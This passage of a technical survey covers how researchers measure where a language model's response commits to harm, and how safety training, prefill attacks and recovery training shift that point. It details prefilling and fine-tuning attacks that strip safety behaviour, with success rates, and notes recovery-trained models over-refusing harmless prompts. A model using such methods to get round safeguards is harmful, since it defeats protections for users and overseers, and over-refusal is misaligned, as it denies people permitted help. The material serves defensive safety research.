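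A change-point model uses only the path that the response took. The same paper therefore adds a survival analysis, which also covers the tokens that could have been sampled but weren't. At each token, the hazard h is the total probability of all the alternatives that would have shifted the outcome by more than a set distance. The chance of getting through the whole response without drawing such a token is the product of the values of 1 − h. (The paper prints the formula as 1 minus the product of the hazards, which would rise with length, but its plotted curves fall.) Small hazards accumulate, so a hazard of 1% at each of 100 tokens leaves a 37% chance of survival. Average survival was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Applied to refusals, the same calculation would give the chance that a response meets a token that turns it towards harm.

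Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, found a way to measure the curve with less computation. They first checked how much of its roughness was real, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 multiple-choice questions. With 1,000 samples at each position instead of 20, most of the small ups and downs disappeared, but the sharp changes remained. The error fell almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected from pure sampling noise.

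Their estimator takes advantage of this by finding the sharp changes, cutting the curve there, and averaging every position with its neighbours in the same segment, giving nearer ones more weight. With 5 samples per alternative at every token of a Llama 3 response, the smoothed curve was as accurate as a raw curve with 22 times as many samples. This equivalent increase in samples was 7.3-fold with 30 samples per alternative and 1.6-fold with 100. When they measured only every fourth token, it was 5.0-fold with 5 samples and 3.3-fold with 30, and there was no gain with 100.

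Smoothing saves computation mostly on the flat stretches. For two outcomes, the distance that *Forking Fast* uses is the change in q. Smoothing still helped near forks of 0.10 or more, but the advantage had gone at 0.15, and at 0.20 the smoothed curve was slightly worse than the raw one. Wide spacing also makes estimates near forks less accurate. With 30 samples, the error there rose from 0.067 when the researchers measured every fourth token to 0.159 when they measured every sixteenth, which in effect missed the fork. The estimator's 90% intervals contained the true value only 48 to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it. For a study of commitment, smoothing is therefore a good way to find candidate places with less computation, but measuring the jumps still requires fresh rollouts.

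### When harm is rare

Estimating a small probability q takes far more rollouts, because the error must be small relative to q. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 harmful rollouts, or about 100/q rollouts in total.

| True q | Rollouts for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | about 1,000,000 |

Such values are common at the prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

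Locating the point of no return in an existing harmful response seldom requires this kind of precision. The curve of q must rise to 1, and ordinary rollouts can estimate q once it is above a few percent. Rare-event methods are useful for the early part of the curve, for finding rare harmful responses to study, and for estimating how often they occur.

**Sampling from a more harmful model.** Importance sampling draws responses from a different model, called the proposal, which produces harmful responses more often. If the proposal writes a harmful response 500 times as often as the original model, that response counts as 1/500 of a harmful rollout. The average is then an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of harm, provided the proposal can produce every harmful response the original can.

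The best possible proposal is built from the committor, q. It gives the next token v the probability p(v | s) · q(s + v)/q(s), which scales each token's original probability by how much the token raises or lowers q. In the letter to Sam, the probability of "Sure," would rise from 0.10 to 0.10 × 0.55/0.10 = 0.55. Every sampled response would then be harmful and carry the same weight, q₀, so a single sample would give the exact answer. But building this proposal requires knowing q at every prefix, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the value at the empty prefix is the probability to be estimated.

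Practical methods approximate this proposal. Angell's team added a "harmful" direction to the model's hidden states, used a tenth of the requests to choose its strength, and let the proposal switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The method requires access to the model's weights. Its smallest estimates, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² reported for one request to Phi-4, also cannot be checked against ordinary sampling, because 10,000 samples are too few. A precise estimate for one wording may not apply to others. For another request to Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 paraphrases raised the probability from about 10⁻⁶ to 0.19.

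Importance sampling is fragile for long responses because a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the proposal makes each token of a harmful response just 5% less likely than the original model does, the weight after 100 tokens is 169, and one such response can dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues train the proposal's weights to produce the event while penalising departures from the original model, and they increase the penalty when a few samples begin to dominate. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error for events below 10⁻⁷ stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of runs. The events were appearances of particular tokens, which are easy to verify but much simpler than harm in a safety-trained assistant.

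*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation that leaves the model unchanged and changes only where the sampling effort goes. Suppose 100 unfinished responses each carry a weight of 0.01, and two look likely to end in harm. The program copies those two until there are 50, each with weight 0.0004, and thins the other 98 down to 50, each with weight 0.0196. The model then continues all 100, and the program regroups them at the next checkpoint. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that end in harm. It is correct on average whatever rule the program uses to group responses, but a poor rule makes it noisy. The ideal rule would group unfinished responses by q.

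A substitute for q therefore has to be good. For toxic stories with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, grouping by the model's hidden states early on and by the judge's score later was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient as plain sampling, and using the judge's score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient, because an unfinished text often gives little sign of how it will end. Even with the best rule, the spread of estimates between runs was larger than their average. On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the method came closer to the reference values than Angell's did with the same number of samples. But in two of the three categories reported in detail, where the probabilities of harm were 2.6% and 3.8%, its estimates varied between runs at least as much as estimates from 1,024 plain samples would.

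Multilevel splitting is related to this method. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) write a rare probability as a product of larger ones, each the chance of reaching the next level of a score from the level before. For example, four steps with a probability of 0.1 each multiply to 10⁻⁴, and a modest sample is enough to measure each step.

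In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied transition path sampling, also from chemistry, to language models. A program cuts a finished response at a random place, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores. Unlike two-way shooting, this only requires the model to write forwards. They varied how strongly the rule favoured extreme scores and combined the results to recover the original model's probabilities. Using about 400 million tokens from a story model with 8 million parameters, the method reached reading-difficulty scores orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling did with the same number of tokens. They think their estimates for the rarest scores are probably right only to the order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that changes gradually,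 which a yes-or-no judge doesn't provide. When Yang's team tried it on events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it found no instances.

**Extrapolating from a less safe variant.** Developers often have a version of the same model with less safety training, for which harm is common. One can mix the two models' raw token scores in varying proportions, measure the rate of harm where it is high enough to count, and extend the trend to the original model. If the rate were 0.4 with 40% of the original in the mix, 0.04 with 60% and 0.004 with 80%, a straight line through the logarithms would give 0.0004 for the original alone. On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than plain sampling to distinguish requests that the model answered at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered. This result tests only how well the method ranks requests, not the accuracy of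 its probability estimates. The straight-line trend has been observed but has no theory behind it, and the estimate could be wrong if the two models do harm in different ways. For example, if the variant threatens Sam openly and the original would only hint, the trend for open threats can't be used to estimate the rate of hints.

These are all estimates, and none can guarantee that q is above or below a given value. Nazeri and colleagues obtain a guaranteed lower bound by exploring the tree and adding up the probability of the harmful branches they find. They use the hidden states to choose which branches to explore. A bad choice wastes computation but cannot make the bound wrong, as long as the judge is right. The bound can be very loose. In one test on a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 6 × 10⁻⁷, while the upper limit from the same amount of plain sampling was 0.049.

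### When the judge is wrong

More rollouts do nothing about a judge's mistakes. If the judge's label is the definition of harm, there is no mistake to correct. Usually, though, the judge stands in for what careful people would say. Suppose it catches 90% of truly harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The measured fraction is then

0.90q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.85q,

so the curve runs from 0.05 to 0.90 whatever the truth. For the letter to Sam, it would look like this.

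| Latest words | True q | Measured q |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| "Sure," | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "here is the letter." | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| The threat | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The measured curve never reaches 0.95, so a researcher who trusted it would conclude that the response had no point of no return. Every jump also shrinks by 15%, so a true jump of 0.3 falls below a threshold of 0.3.

If the two error rates are known, q equals the measured value minus 0.05, all divided by 0.85. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. In practice, the error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected value and a way to choose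 which responses to label to make that interval shorter.

The correction magnifies sampling error. Dividing by 0.85 increases it by 18%, which is tolerable, but if a judge catches 60% of harmful responses and flags 40% of safe ones, the divisor is only 0.20 and the error grows fivefold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimator becomes unstable in such cases. Rare harm is even harder to measure. At q = 0.0001, the judge in the example flags 5.0085% of rollouts, and nearly every flag is false. Recovering q would require knowing the false-alarm rate to within a few millionths, so someone has to check the flagged responses by hand or with a much better judge.

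Reusing one calibration for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on each, as the same paper points out. Using one calibration for a whole committor curve similarly assumes that the judge makes the same errors after every prefix, which is doubtful. The judge may wrongly label rollouts as harmful more often when they begin "Sure, here is the letter." and then back out than when they refuse from the start. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 20% after those words, the measured curve would jump by up to 0.15 with no change in q.

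It is safest to have people label some rollouts from both sides of any jump that matters. The 2026 paper on bias also covers an estimator called PPI++, which suits this arrangement. It starts with the average human label and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's average over all the rollouts and its average over the labelled ones. Suppose people label 40 of 200 rollouts from a prefix and call 55% of them harmful, while the judge flags 50% of those 40 and 52% of all 200. With a multiple of 1, the estimate is 0.55 + (0.52 − 0.50) = 0.57. Because the labelled rollouts are a random sample from the same prefix, the estimate doesn't assume that the judge makes the same errors elsewhere.

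## Why might safety be decided in the first few tokens?

In a model trained to refuse, q should change mostly near the start of a response, for two reasons. Safety training mainly changes how the model begins its responses, and the beginning of a response strongly predicts how it will end.

### What refusal training changes

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that changes a model's output mainly over the first few tokens. They used Llama 2 and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters, which newer generations have since replaced. They compared each aligned (safety-trained) model with its base model, which has only learned to continue text.

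To find where in a response the two models differ, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. After a prefix s, it is

D(s) = Σ p_aligned(v | s) · ln[p_aligned(v | s) / p_base(v | s)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. Suppose there are only two options, "I" and "Sure,". If the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.30, the divergence is 0.96. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, it is only 0.005.

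To get harmful text for both models to predict, the researchers had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. They then averaged the divergence at each token position of those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned models predicted its next tokens much as the base models did.

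A second experiment shows why changing the opening can be enough. The researchers forced base models to begin with a refusal and had GPT-4 judge what followed.

| Forced opening | Harmful responses, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

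Each figure is an estimate of q for the base model, averaged over the prompts. For Llama, the longest opening reduced the odds of harm about a hundredfold, even though the model had no safety training. Base models tend to continue a refusal as a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect by making a refusal opening likely. The aligned models fit this pattern. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

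The same team also tried to undo the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it further on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Six training steps raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most over the first few tokens. They then repeated the attack with a penalty that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later ones much less. The completed attack produced 4.6% harmful responses with the penalty and 88.9% without it. This is better evidence than the divergence curve because it shows that preserving the opening preserves most of the safety. The result applies to responses whose opening the model writes itself.

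### Why later tokens get little training

Making the first token of a harmful answer a thousand times less likely makes the whole answer a thousand times less likely, even if nothing else changes. Ordinary training also creates little pressure to change anything else.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write examples that start complying with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and learns from the score each one receives. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings that could be given a low score.

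Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives a formula for the signal at each position. In the simplest case, where training can adjust the raw score of each token after each prefix separately, a small increase in the score of token v after prefix s changes the overall probability of harm at the rate

P(the response reaches s) · p(v | s) · [q(s + v) − q(s)].

For the first word "Sure," in the letter to Sam, this rate is 1 × 0.10 × (0.55 − 0.10) = 0.045. For the last step after "Sure, here is the letter.", q is already 0.96. Only 5% of responses reach that prefix, and a harmful ending raises q by only 0.04, so the rate is 0.05 × 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.002. Training therefore pushes about 23 times harder on the first word. Training usually also penalises departures from the base model, which discourages late changes that barely reduce harm.

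Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the position by which harm is fully determined. Past it, q can't change, so the signal is exactly zero. In a real model, q seldom reaches exactly 0 or 1 before the end, so the later signal is usually weak but not zero.

Training on even the later words of a refusal changes the model relatively little. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two Llama base models predicted one refusal and one harmful answer to each of 256 harmful instructions. For both kinds of response, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, to around 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the correct token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so words the model expects change it less. Lyu and colleagues prove that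 training leaves late positions nearly unchanged if p is close to 1 there. At an average of 0.5, the push is still half its maximum, so their measurements suggest that the training signal weakens at later positions but does not disappear.

The data used to train models on human preferences may add to the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that what distinguishes a preferred response from a rejected one often lies in the early tokens.

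Young's formula shows that training concentrates wherever q changes most, but it doesn't explain why q should change most at the start. The refusal-opening experiment suggests that the base model's existing tendencies are part of the reason, and a statistical theory shows how a few words can have so much influence.

### How a few words can settle the outcome

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) studies critical windows, short stretches of generation in which a feature of the final output is decided. The paper treats a model's output as a mixture of modes, such as a safe mode and a harmful one, as if the model picked a mode at random, with fixed weights, and then wrote a response from it. The model need not actually make such a choice. Sorting all possible finished responses by the judge's label always gives such a mixture, in which the weight of the harmful mode is q₀, the value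 of q at the prompt.

The committor at a prefix is then the probability that a response with this opening belongs to the harmful mode. Bayes' rule gives

q(s) / (1 − q(s)) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × P(s | harmful) / P(s | safe).

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common the opening is among harmful responses than among safe ones. Each new token multiplies the odds of harm by its own ratio. In the following invented example, q starts at 0.05.

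| Next token | Probability in harmful mode | Probability in safe mode | Ratio | Odds of harm | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | – | – | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Sure" | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| "," | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| "here" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 6.3 | 0.86 |
| "is" | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 | 12.6 | 0.93 |

Three ordinary words multiply the odds by 240 and raise q above 0.9 because they are rare in safe responses, not because of what they mean. The comma is equally common in both modes, so it doesn't change q.

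The two explanations are connected because safety training makes refusals begin alike, which makes every other opening rare among safe responses. Nearly all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to HEx-PHI were safe, and only 3.9% lacked one of the two stock openings. If all prompts were alike, avoiding those openings would multiply the odds of harm by at most 1/0.039, or about 26. That would raise q from 0.05 to at most 0.57. A specific phrase such as "Sure, here is" can be even rarer in safe responses and raise q much more.

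### The critical-window theorem

The main theorem in *Blink of an eye* concerns rollouts from the first n tokens of finished responses. Let A be a set of modes and B a set that contains A. Write P_A for the distribution of finished responses from A, and P_Aⁿ for the distribution of their first n tokens. The total variation distance, TV, between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose that for some small ε

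TV(P_Aⁿ, P_Bⁿ) ≤ ε and TV(P_Bⁿ, P_restⁿ) ≥ 1 − ε²,

where "rest" means all the modes outside B. Take responses from A, cut them after n tokens, let the whole model continue them, and call the distribution of the results R. Then

TV(R, P_B) ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2),

where W is the total weight of the modes outside B divided by the weight of those inside it. In words, if openings from A look like openings from B in general, and unlike those from anywhere else, the continuations look like typical responses from B. The first n tokens have settled that the response belongs to B, but not that it belongs to A. A critical window is the stretch over which the opening narrows the response down from a larger set of modes to a smaller one.

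The proof compares R with P_B in two stages.

1. Let the whole model continue openings from A and openings from B. Applying the same random procedure to two distributions can't move them further apart, so the results differ by at most ε.
2. Start only from openings in B, and compare continuing with the whole model to continuing with B's modes alone. The results differ only as far as Bayes' rule gives the opening some chance of having come from outside B. Because the openings barely overlap, that chance is on average at most max(1, W) · ε/√2.

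Adding the two limits gives the theorem.

If A and B are both the harmful mode, the theorem implies that q is high on average along harmful responses once their openings barely overlap with those of safe responses. The guarantee is weak when harm is rare. For example, if q₀ = 0.05, then W = 19, and even a distance of 0.999 between harmful and safe openings guarantees only that cut harmful responses end in harm at least 54% of the time.

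A simpler argument for two modes gives a much tighter bound. The average of 1 − q over harmful responses is at most the sum, over all openings s, of the smaller of P(s | harmful) and W · P(s | safe). When W is at least 1, this sum is at most W(1 − TV), which is 0.019 here, so the average q is at least 0.98.

### Where the window lies

None of this shows that the window is short or that it comes at the start. Before the first token, harmful and safe openings are identical because both are empty. By the end of the response, they don't overlap, because the judge has labelled them differently. The change has to happen somewhere in between, but it could take the whole response. With more than two modes, there may be no length at which both of the theorem's conditions hold, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is then vacuous.

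The width of the window depends on how well each token distinguishes the modes. One of their examples models solving a mathematics problem as a series of steps forwards or backwards. A strong solver steps forwards with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ, and the width of the window is proportional to 1/Δ². Raising the probability of one mode from 5% to 90% takes about 63 steps on average if Δ is 0.1, and about 6,400 if it is 0.01. By the same reasoning, an answer that becomes harmful only because its technical details are precise could have a wide or late window.

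In Li and colleagues' jailbreak example, the window falls at the first tokens because they assume that safe responses always begin with some form of refusal. They apply the same model to a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude switched from writing code to looking at pictures of Yellowstone. There, the window opens when the two kinds of behaviour first diverge, which can be well into the task. Locating the window for harmful completions requires measurements on real responses, such as the first-token risks that Zhou and Wang estimated.

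### What the divergence curve leaves open

A small KL divergence at later tokens doesn't prove that a model can't recover from a harmful opening, because it only measures how much the aligned model differs from its base model. If the base model recovers 30% of the time and the aligned model behaves identically after the opening, the divergence there is zero even though the aligned model also recovers 30% of the time.

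Small differences at each token can also add up. Suppose that after a harmful opening, the base model switches to a refusal with probability 0.001 at each token, and the aligned model with probability 0.02. If the models are otherwise the same, the divergence between them is only about 0.04 per token. Over 100 tokens, however, the base model switches to a refusal about 10% of the time and the aligned model about 87% of the time.

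A larger late divergence also does not show that a model can recover. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that on Llama 3.1 8B the divergence fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones, still well above zero. Among the tokens to which the base model gave more probability than the aligned model did, the most frequent were punctuation, formatting and common words, so part of the remaining difference may be stylistic.

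According to Young, training that targets the first few tokens also shifts later predictions, because a model uses the same weights at every position. Young predicts that an aligned model can differ from its base model at late positions and yet be no more likely to recover from a harmful completion. Testing this requires measuring both how much the two models' predictions differ at those positions and how often each model recovers.

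An experiment by Bach and colleagues suggests that the remaining difference isn't only a matter of style. They forced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to begin with four tokens of a harmful answer, then lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This exaggerated the aligned model's differences from the base model, and the share of successful attacks fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The difference between the models beyond the fourth token therefore still seems to contain a tendency towards safe responses, although it is often too weak to change the outcome on its own. The exaggeration also raised the divergence to between 6 and 10, so the altered model continued text very differently from the original.

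Some newer training methods produce high divergence throughout the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports this on safety prompts, with little divergence on general prompts, for a method that trains models to reason about safety. The paper interprets this pattern as deep alignment, but high divergence alone can't show that a model recovers more often from a harmful opening. A direct test is to force such an opening and count how often the model recovers. When Qi and colleagues did this, harm rose quickly with the length of the opening, and training on examples of recovery greatly reduced that harm.

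### Moving the decision

If training helps determine where a response commits to complying or refusing, different training should be able to move that point. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this. Its method is meant for conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment of the user's intent and then a decision, "COMPLY" or "REFUSE". In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model for making the right decision in the last turn, provided a reply follows.

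After the training, Llama 3.1 8B's average share of safe responses across five benchmarks rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. Instructions without the training gave only 66.3%, so the new format accounted for little of the gain. The trained model also refused more harmless requests, 20.4% on one benchmark compared with 10.0% before. When the researchers removed the decision line and kept the assessment, safety fell on every benchmark. It fell much less when they removed the assessment and kept the decision.

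They also computed the KL divergence between the trained model and an untrained one with the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment normally appears, peaked near the usual position of the decision, and then faded. It seems to have moved away from the first few tokens, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers scored every model on the ordinary model's direct answers, which contain no assessment or decision. They took the decision's position from separate responses.

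Their interventions are more convincing. On 104 final turns of attacks, they replaced the assessment and decision with their own text and let the model write the reply. The untrained models replied safely every time after a forced "REFUSE", but far less often after a forced "COMPLY". The trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones even after "COMPLY", so training had changed the replies as well as the decision and made a decision to comply less final.

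Random sampling gives a rough estimate of q after each decision. For direct harmful requests to the untrained Llama model, a few samples switched from "REFUSE" to "COMPLY". About two-thirds of those ended in a harmful reply, compared with almost none of the samples that stayed with "REFUSE". The word "COMPLY" therefore marks a large commitment jump, but a q of about 0.67 is well short of a point of no return.

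A decision to refuse can also be reversed. Inserting the first handful of tokens of a harmful answer after a forced "REFUSE" removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model stayed safe through longer insertions, but the trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than its untrained version.

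## What do prefilled responses show about turning back?

Prefilling is a direct test of recovery. A researcher forces the opening of a harmful answer and counts how often the continuation is harmful. Repeating this with the same answer cut after 5, 10 and 20 tokens gives q at three points along one path. Published curves average the result over many prompts. For n prompts, the harm rate at prefill length k is

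H(k) = (1/n) Σ q(sᵢₖ),

where sᵢₖ is prompt i followed by the first k tokens of its harmful answer. The recovery rate is 1 − H(k).

The judge should read only the newly written text. A long prefill is usually harmful itself, so a judge that flagged any harmful sentence in the whole response would set q to 1 whatever the model did next. In these experiments, turning back means adding no further harm. H(k) also depends on the sampling settings. Under greedy decoding, it is the share of prompts whose single continuation is harmful.

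q need not behave like a martingale along a prefilled response, because the model did not sample the tokens. It can rise steadily, and it usually does when researchers chose the text for being harmful.

### How quickly recovery disappears

Qi and colleagues measured such a curve in 2024, using the same harmful answers as for their divergence measurements. Llama-2-7B-Chat's harm rate was near zero without a prefill and rose to 42.1% after five forced tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty. Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, and the curve then flattened. After forty tokens of a harmful answer, the model still turned back in 43% of cases.

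Many later models recover less often. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 2,500 tokens. They trained a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and cut its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens, at different depths. They then had each tested model continue the cut answers and searched its next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, refusals fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 forced tokens, including for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals fell more slowly but were below 25% after 100 tokens.

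In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tested newer models with a better judge, a classifier that read up to 512 newly generated tokens. They found the following harm rates on the 313 requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark, under greedy decoding.

| Model | No prefill | Short generic opening | 500 forced tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |
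| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |

The short opening and the 500 tokens are different texts, so the columns do not show the same text at different lengths. Still, a short opening was enough to make most continuations harmful. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried more than 20 prefilling strategies and found the technique effective against every major open-weight model. Some reasoning models partly resisted generic openings but not openings tailored to them.

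Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill it. Users can prefill a commercial model only if the provider's interface accepts a partly written response. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered this for Claude, and Zhang and colleagues prefilled Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* warned in January 2026 about services that let users define response prefixes. In its tests, prefilled reasoning raised attack success from 0.6% to 96.5% for one open-weight model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. Providers can add or withdraw the feature with any release, so these papers don't establish which services offered it in late 2026.

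### Training models to turn back

If models seldom recover because they have seen few examples of recovery, training on such examples should help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, each made of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the times an example was used, the refusal came immediately, and the other half it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The training cut the harm rate from 42.1% to 2.8% with five forced tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

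The protection weakens beyond the depths covered in training. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training. After 500 forced tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary model refused at most 1.3% of the time. The recovery training was also easy to undo. Fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions cut refusals after 100 forced tokens from 90% to 10%.

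A model can also score well on recovery by refusing too much in general. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested five models before and after training on recovery examples, using 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of requests that only sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B answered 98% of these before the training and 26% after it. Gemma 2 2B fell from 98% to 40%. Qwen2.5 14B showed no such loss, and Gemma 2 9B still answered every prompt but gained little protection. The average success rate of six prompt-based jailbreaks against it fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

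Coalson and Hong's own method trains models without forced openings. It finds a direction in the hidden states that the model relies on to refuse, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It repeats this up to ten times, aiming for refusal to survive the loss of any one internal signal. They tested the models on 200 harmful requests, forcing the first 5 to 25 tokens of each response. Attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7% on average across five models and all the lengths.

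That average is a poor guide to any single model. Three of the five stayed at or below 5.5%, while Llama 3 8B stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%, contributing about 17 of the 21.7 points. But it was also the most robust of the five against the six prompt-based jailbreaks, which succeeded against it 0.5% of the time on average. Training can therefore make q very low at the prompt, even for prompts designed to raise it, but leave it high a few tokens into a harmful answer.

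Bach and colleagues also trained for safety later in the response by penalising the tokens that the base model favours in harmful contexts. Their results varied widely between models.

| Model | Prefill success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Llama-2-7B-Chat's harm rate under prefilling started at 23.0% here but reached 57.0% in Qi and colleagues' test. The rate depends on the prompts, prefixes and judge as well as the model.

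Bach and colleagues also sorted 384 of Qwen3 8B's prefilled responses by whether the model discussed safety. Before the training, 145 did, but 136 of those were still harmful, typically because the discussion came after the harmful content. After the training, 231 discussed safety, and 196 of those were safe. Counting safety discussions would therefore have greatly overstated how often the original model turned back.

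A refusal can also turn harmful partway through. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into a refusal and found that it could redirect the response even after a long stretch of refusing. They argue that training should cover harmful states throughout a response, and they propose inserting harmful passages at several random places in a refusal and training on the one most likely to lead to harm. Their result gives reason to doubt that refusal is an absorbing state when someone else can write part of the response, but it doesn't show how often a model would write such a passage itself.

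### Inserting the assistant header again

Zhang and colleagues found a way to restore refusals without further training. In a chat model's input, a marker called the assistant header opens each of the model's turns, and safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests immediately after it. When the researchers inserted the header again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model often refused.

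Their method, Any-Depth Alignment, applies this in three steps.

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, a program copies the response so far and adds the header to the copy.
2. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens.
3. If the new tokens contain a refusal, the program returns the refusal and stops the response. Otherwise it discards the copy and lets the original continue.

A second version doesn't generate any text. It inserts the header, reads the hidden state at one of the header's tokens, and stops the response if a probe classifies that state as harmful. Here are the refusal rates for Gemma 2 9B after 500 forced tokens, where a stop by the probe counts as a refusal.

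| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained on recoveries | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Header, then continue | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Header, then probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Inserting the header also brought Claude Sonnet 4 back above 95% after 500 forced tokens. It helped less with models whose original safety training was weaker, such as a DeepSeek model, but the probe still detected nearly everything for those models.

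To train the probe, the researchers took 22,000 harmless answers and 11,000 harmful ones and inserted the header every 25 tokens, up to the 500th, which gave about 600,000 training examples. On examples not used in training, probes on the header were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families. Probes on the last written token did substantially worse at every layer. In a two-dimensional plot for Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless answers overlapped at the start of the response. Further in, they became easier to tell apart at the header and harder at the last written token. The researchers attribute this to the header gathering evidence about everything before it, while the state at an ordinary token mostly serves to continue the text.

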